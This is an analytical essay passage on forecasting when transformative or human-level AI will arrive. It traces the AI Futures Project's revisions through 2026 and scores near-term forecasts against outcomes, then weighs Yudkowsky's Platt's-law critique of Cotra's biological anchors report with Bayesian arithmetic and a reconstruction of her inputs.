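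Kokotajlo's median still moved about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026, which doubled his horizon. Under a constant hazard rate, a year of waiting would account for only one of those years. The rest required evidence that AI would take longer than he had expected, and there was some. Kokotajlo mentioned a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In August he largely agreed with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier seen good arguments that AI might by then complete eight-hour software tasks half of the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found that the length of task AI could manage was doubling every 135 days, faster than the earlier rate of about 210, but without the jump that those arguments allowed for. A forecaster who had thought that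 jump reasonably likely was right to move later when it didn't happen, even though AI was improving quickly.

Other revisions that year came from finding mistakes. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 in July partly because of corrections to the project's model. A new model in December put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes the change largely to the assumption that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate it. An ideal Bayesian would never need such corrections, because better arithmetic is not evidence about the world. People who build complicated models cannot avoid them, and a critic should count them separately from responses to events.

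In 2026 the forecasts turned round. The project's medians for the Automated Coder moved as follows.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April revision mainly to faster progress on METR's coding tasks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also shortened the tasks that an Automated Coder must complete with 80% reliability from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the second change brings the milestone about six months closer, out of a total shift of roughly a year and a half. So perhaps a third of the revision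 came from a judgement about what the milestone requires, and most of the rest came from measurements.

By August the project had a second way to estimate the date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple version. Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would make them twenty times as fast, and that the speed-up minus one was doubling every five months. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median was six months earlier because he combined several methods. From then on, the forecasts were also conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. Some of the forecasters had already assumed this, but for anyone who had allowed for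 government intervention, the new condition makes the date earlier without any new evidence.

The August forecasts are detailed enough to show how each author's median wait should change if no Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of one by January 2027, four and a half months away, whereas a constant median wait would have implied about 19%. The probability in his forecast therefore rises to a peak, and his median wait should shrink at first as that peak approaches. Lifland's median was only two years later than Kokotajlo's, but he left a 10% chance that the milestone would not arrive until after October 2070. If the next few years pass without an Automated Coder, that long tail will dominate his forecast, and to be coherent he should expect a longer wait than he did in 2026.

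The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the November update, individual forecasters put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

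Their reasoning was close to textbook Bayesian updating. They took METR's report to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a figure that high by November had less than a 4% chance. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched it, in which the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But a result this surprising may mean the model is wrong, in which case the few simulations that happen to match it are a poor guide to what comes next. They looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

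Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were overreacting to them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that faster AI research is evidence about automating research, not about whether an automated researcher would soon lead to an AI that beats experts at everything. That second step, which METR did not study, may depend on collecting data in other fields. He also doubts that AI's help explains most of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to twelve times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their best models, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Extra computing power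 for experiments could account for much of the difference.

These objections apply more strongly to the forecast for TED-AI than to the one for the Superhuman AI Researcher, so the two forecasts should not change by the same amount.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November updates but writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that many people were making up for an earlier failure to update, since the AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months. If he is right, an observer could have predicted the revisions, which would make them incoherent even if the new dates are accurate. Kokotajlo's record slightly supports his claim. Kokotajlo revised his dates seven times between February 2025 and November 2026, four times later and then three times earlier. If a coin toss decided each direction, seven revisions would include at most one reversal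 11% of the time. Slow reactions would produce such runs, but so would a disappointing year followed by a year of rapid progress.

### Forecasts scored in late 2026

Long-range dates will take years to check, but forecasters have also predicted nearer events. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who wrote *The case for AGI by 2030*, compared the previous 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself, and found that most had expected slower progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

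| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
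| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts on the two benchmarks were higher than most. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and that experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because things they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. AI 2027 was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

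The rows are not fully independent results, because AI progress sped up in 2024 and anyone who expected the old trend to return would have been too low on every benchmark at once. Todd says that his early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise in the middle of the range, where going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%. Most of the public predictions about 2025 that jessicata checked had overestimated progress, but they came disproportionately from people who expected a great deal of progress very soon. Neither scorecard shows that forecasters in general tend to guess too high or too low.

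Mathematics provides the clearest test of a long-range forecast. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, thirty years away. In September 2026, less than two years later, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that settled one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a median wait of thirty years would imply about a 4% chance of one this soon, so the researchers were either unlucky or far too pessimistic. AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. Todd had been pessimistic too, giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

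People who misjudged AI's progress in mathematics may not have misjudged when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but someone can hold one belief without the other. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is several decades away because he thinks benchmarks poorly measure what remains to be done. High scores in 2026 refute someone who predicted human-level AI in 2050 because they expected slow progress on benchmarks, but they are much weaker evidence against Erdil, whose forecast depends on how quickly AI can take over ordinary work.

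## Whether the pattern discredits a new forecast

A new forecasting method has no record of its own, so critics often compare its forecasts with those of earlier methods. Yudkowsky did this in 2021 when he invoked Platt's law against Cotra's 2020 report, which put the median date for transformative AI near 2052. Enough time has since passed to compare some of the report's inputs with what happened.

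### How Cotra reached 2052

Cotra's report used comparisons with biology, which she called "biological anchors", to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. The lowest of her six estimates was 10^24 operations, roughly what a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The highest was 10^41, a rough total for every animal brain in evolutionary history. She spread 90% of her probability over the six, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. Astral Codex Ten reports that 10^33 operations, a middling estimate, would have cost ten quadrillion dollars at 2020 prices. But Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years, and cheaper chips to halve its price about every two and a half years. She also expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two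 years. Her forecast date is when that budget would cover the cost of training the model.

In the 2021 AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Karnofsky summarized her work for lay readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* and called it the forecast he found most informative.

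Scott Alexander was uneasy that such different anchors led to such similar dates. The highest and lowest requirements differ by 17 powers of ten, yet four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. When he changed several of the inputs at once, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Rapid growth in computing power can explain much of this without any bias in the forecast. If the computing power that developers can use grows 3.6-fold a year, a requirement a thousand times larger delays the date by only about five years, and even 17 powers of ten correspond to only about thirty years. The growth rate matters far more, because an error in it affects every year of the forecast.

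### What Yudkowsky objected to

Yudkowsky wrote his critique as a dialogue with an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy. His character predicts that two years before AI ends the world, someone will publish another biologically inspired estimate of thirty years, "exactly as informative then as it is now". A method that gives thirty years whether AI is two years away or sixty cannot help anyone tell those two situations apart.

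This could happen without dishonesty, because nobody could measure some of the model's inputs well. When the spokesman says that algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, Yudkowsky's character replies that he had been wondering which adjustable parameter let the model hit thirty years so exactly. Astral Codex Ten shows how easy such an adjustment is in a parody about a Victorian scientist who assumes that a ship must be as big as the moon to travel through space. In 1858 the largest ship is about 200 metres long and the trend is for length to double every 15 years, but he rounds the doubling time up to 18 years because the ship looks like an outlier. He forecasts space travel in 2052, but without the rounding the date would have been about 2020.

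Another character in Yudkowsky's dialogue, Humbali, argues that a median of thirty years is about as uncertain as anyone can be. A longer median would mean confidently saying that AI probably won't arrive within thirty years, and a shorter one would mean confidently saying that it probably will. Yudkowsky's character replies that a median of 50,000 years spreads the probability even more widely, yet implies near-certainty that AI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Uncertainty alone therefore does not favour thirty years over any other median.

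Most of the dialogue attacks the method itself. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expected human-level AI to arrive when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky thinks comparing numbers of operations is no better, because a machine will differ from a brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses energy. The amount of computation it needs also depends on how much researchers know about building minds, which nobody can plot on a graph.

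Readers disagreed about how much Platt's law adds to this. Adam Shimi, who counted six uses of Platt's name in some 20,000 words, thought that removing the law would leave every real argument intact. Daniel Kokotajlo thought it mattered as evidence that bias had guided Cotra's choice of inputs. Kokotajlo wrote that there would have been less reason to suspect bias if forecasters had typically said ten or sixty years instead of thirty.

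### Karnofsky's and Alexander's replies

Karnofsky denied that Cotra's forecast was less credible for resembling Moravec's. He read Moravec as predicting AI between 2010 and 2020, and his own median estimate was about 2060. By those figures Moravec was 40 to 50 years too early, but Karnofsky still found the forecast impressive for a technology that nobody knew how to build, since most people in 1988 would have said that AI was nowhere close. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Karnofsky did, so he had even more reason to think well of Moravec's forecast. If AI arrives in the 2030s, "a few decades" was a good estimate for much of the late twentieth century.

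He also denied that the method leads everyone to thirty years. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky put his own median at 40 years and said that several people who had used the same report had medians of 15 years or less. Cotra's calculation was only one input to these forecasts. He described it as a soft upper bound, because somebody might well find a cheaper route to transformative AI before developers could afford the brute-force one.

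Alexander doubted that Cotra's 32-year horizon discredited her forecast, even under his weaker versions of the law. Any collection of forecasts has some average horizon. When Barnett excluded the most distant predictions from his regression, the median was 25 years. Alexander asked whether the seven-year gap was enough to clear her forecast, and whether that was even the right question.

### How much a suspicious horizon should count

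A better question is how much more often an uninformative method would give thirty years than an informative one. Call a method "habitual" if its answer depends on what sounds reasonable, and "informative" if its answer depends on when AI will arrive. By Bayes' rule,

odds of habitual after the answer = odds before × P(thirty years | habitual) / P(thirty years | informative).

Suppose a reader initially thinks a forecasting method is equally likely to be habitual or informative. They think a habitual method would give an answer between 25 and 35 years 60% of the time, and an informative method used in 2020 would do so 20% of the time. An answer in that range is therefore three times as likely if the method is habitual, which raises the probability that it is habitual from 50% to 75%. That is a substantial change, but it leaves a 25% chance that the method is informative.

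The 20% depends on when the reader expects AI. Someone who already thinks it will probably come around 2050 might expect an informative method to give that date 60% of the time. The ratio is then one, and the familiar number is no reason for suspicion. Someone who is fairly sure that AI will come by 2035 might put the chance at 5%, which raises the probability of "habitual" to 92%. Most of this reader's suspicion comes from disagreeing with the date, and they would be just as suspicious of a sixty-year forecast if habitual methods often gave that answer. Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050, so the thirty-year forecast looked more suspicious to him than to Karnofsky.

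Deciding that a method is probably habitual gives no reason to move the expected date earlier or later. Suppose the first reader gave a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2050 before seeing Cotra's report, and would give 50% if they knew the method was informative. If they think there is a 25% chance that it is, their estimate should now be 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 40% = 42.5%. If they were certain that the method was habitual, they would stay at 40%. A reader who instead lowers the figure to 20% because "people always say thirty years" is treating the law as evidence that AI is far away, which this calculation does not support.

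### Running the method as of earlier years

Applying the method to the information available in earlier years could show whether it is informative or habitual. If it habitually puts human-level AI about thirty years away, it would have given a date of about 2030 when used in 2000 and about 2040 when used in 2010. The two dates from an informative method should be roughly the same, apart from the effect of new evidence.

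In this example, the reader thinks that an informative method has a 50% chance of giving about 2050 in both earlier years and a 5% chance of giving about thirty years both times. For a habitual method, the chances are 5% and 60%. The table combines these chances with the original answer from 2020.

| Result of the earlier runs | Probability that the method is habitual |
|---|---|
| No earlier runs | 75% |
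| About 2050 both times | 23% |
| About thirty years both times | 97% |
| About 2050 both times, but the forecaster chose the inputs afterwards | 71% |

In the last row, the forecaster already knows that an answer of 2050 would vindicate the method. If knowing this raises a habitual method's chance of producing 2050 from 5% to 40%, the test has almost no value. Yudkowsky raises the same worry when he says that anyone looking back can find some trend that events followed. The imaginary spokesman claims Cotra's report shows that the method would also have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years. Yudkowsky's character answers that people keep trying this and it has never worked.

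The arithmetic of the method does favour a fixed date. Let R be the computation required, C the amount that developers can afford in year t, and g the factor by which that amount grows each year. The forecast date is

t + log(R/C) / log(g).

Suppose the computation developers can afford grows tenfold every two years, and in 2010 they were short by a factor of 10¹⁵. Closing that gap would take thirty years, so the forecast would be 2040. By 2020 they would be short by a factor of 10¹⁰, which would take twenty years to close, so the forecast would still be 2040. To keep saying "thirty years", forecasters would have to raise their estimate of R tenfold every two years or keep lowering their estimate of future growth.

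Forecasters did raise their estimates of R. Moravec asked when a computer could match the operations a brain performs each second, while Cotra asked when developers could afford to train such a system, which takes vastly more computation than running it. As Yudkowsky points out, researchers came to see huge training runs as necessary only after deep learning took over the field, so Moravec had no reason to include them. Applying Cotra's method as of 1990 would therefore credit a forecaster with a discovery nobody had made yet. Karnofsky himself wrote that similar estimates would not have made much sense in 1990, because people did not have enough information. Applying a formula to earlier years can test whether it gives a stable date, but not whether anyone would have chosen it then.

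Yudkowsky proposed a narrower test of Cotra's assumption that better algorithms only halve the computing power required every two to three years. If that were true, researchers using methods from before 2017 should have been able to match the language model GPT-2 with about twice the computing power. Researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing power of DeepMind's AlphaGo. He thought both implications absurd. Cotra replied in the comments that she was allowing a good team a few years to adapt old methods to the extra computing power. She thought such a team could have matched the GPT models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computing power, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more. She was unsure of the exact ratios, so the exchange did not settle how fast algorithms were improving.

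### Later runs of the method

Forecasters have since applied the method with newer information, and these later runs don't have the problem of hindsight. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and gave about a 15% chance by 2030 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). One of her main reasons was that she had come to think AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could then help to build the rest. This part of the change reflected a less demanding view of what transformative AI required, not faster progress towards it.

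Davidson added that feedback to the model in 2023. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements of recent growth into Davidson's version, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective.

| Year | Forecast | Median date | Horizon | Date under Platt's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra's report | 2052 | 32 years | 2050 |
| 2022 | Cotra's own view | 2040 | 18 years | 2052 |
| 2023 | Davidson's model | 2043 | 20 years | 2053 |
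| 2025 | Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures | 2030 | 5 years | 2055 |

A method that always put AI thirty years away would not have given these results. They are weaker evidence against forecasters adjusting a model until it agrees with respectable opinion, because respectable opinion also moved toward earlier dates over the same period. A reader who commented on the retrospective at Astral Codex Ten suspected this kind of social pressure but admitted that the hypothesis is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". Someone replied that they used to think forecasters gave early dates because they hoped to live to see AI, but now thought the bias had gone the other way. Crox's figure is the hardest of the four to explain by social pressure, because its main changes came from measured growth rates.

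### The input that was wrong

Cotra did well on the inputs that looked boldest. She and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They didn't account for companies also training each model for longer. Their large mistake was about algorithms, which Cotra had assumed would become about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%.

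She had relied mainly on one paper, which compared six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. It found that the computation needed to match the 2012 model had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two to three years because she expected slower progress on a task that researchers could not yet measure or work on directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted that warning in a critique of the report, but only as an aside to an argument about Moore's law.

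A simplified version of the calculation shows how much each mistake mattered. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations, one ten-billionth of the mid-range requirement of 10^33. The first column gives the yearly growth in effective computing power, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it.

| Yearly growth | Assumption | Date of reaching 10^33 |
|---|---|---|
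| 3.6 times | Cotra's figures | 2038 |
| 4.7 times | Algorithms improve as fast as in the image-recognition paper | 2035 |
| 8.3 times | Only the figure for algorithms corrected | 2031 |
| 10.7 times | All of Epoch AI's figures | 2030 |

Cotra's full model gave a later date than 2038, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and gave some weight to much larger requirements. But in the simplified version, her decision to lengthen the halving time accounts for only about three of the eight years between the first row and the last. If a wish for a respectable answer influenced that decision, its effect was limited. About half of the eight years came from the paper she relied on, which gave too slow a rate. Platt's law could still have played a part, because a forecaster whose model gives a reasonable-looking date has less reason to check the weakest input.

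Treating the growth rates as single numbers also made the forecast too confident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made this criticism and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. Cotra's report gave only a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, and the corrected model's median is now close to that year.

### Whom the outcome favours

Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of letting badly founded timelines control its funding, and invited others to prove him wrong, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. In the discussion that followed, he called his critique of Cotra's report "clearly correct in retrospect". He has a good case on two points. He had said her dates were too late, and his remark about an adjustable parameter concerned the input that turned out to be wrong.

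His reasons have held up less well. He expected new methods to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, and suspected that a model with GPT's exact design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Alexander finds in his retrospective that no such change of method had occurred by early 2026, and that progress since 2020 had come from the growth in effective computing power that Cotra set out to measure. But he credits Yudkowsky with arguing that AI would come before the 2050s either way, because researchers would look for something better if deep learning was too slow.

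Commenters on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* disputed whether Yudkowsky's own dates were better. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which one commenter read as a median of late 2028. Yudkowsky answered that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things, and that he had named a direction only because people insisted on one.

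Cotra's record also looks better beside those of other forecasters. She predicted a billion-dollar training run by 2025. According to one commenter, superforecasters said in 2022 that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. Anyone who dismissed her report and relied on them instead would have been much further off. Cotra has continued to underestimate short-term progress. In early 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

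The outcome provides little support for Platt's law itself. People had mostly used the law to mock enthusiasts whose dates came and went without AI, so many of those who heard "another thirty-year forecast" would have taken it to mean that AI was further away than that. Alexander noticed in 2022 that Yudkowsky was attempting the harder task of discrediting a forecast he thought was too late by comparing Cotra with forecasters who had been too early. That comparison could not show that Cotra's dates were too late. Yudkowsky's character in the dialogue eventually says that the biological method provides very little information about when AI will arrive, and that he separately thinks Cotra's dates are too late.

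Even the verdict that Cotra's forecast was too late is provisional. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050. Cotra's milestone is also more demanding than human-level AI, since it requires the world economy to be able to grow by 20% to 30% a year, compared with 2% to 3% now. One commenter expects the most prominent predictions of AI by 2027 to prove much too early. If they do, Cotra would deserve some credit for arguing against such short timelines.
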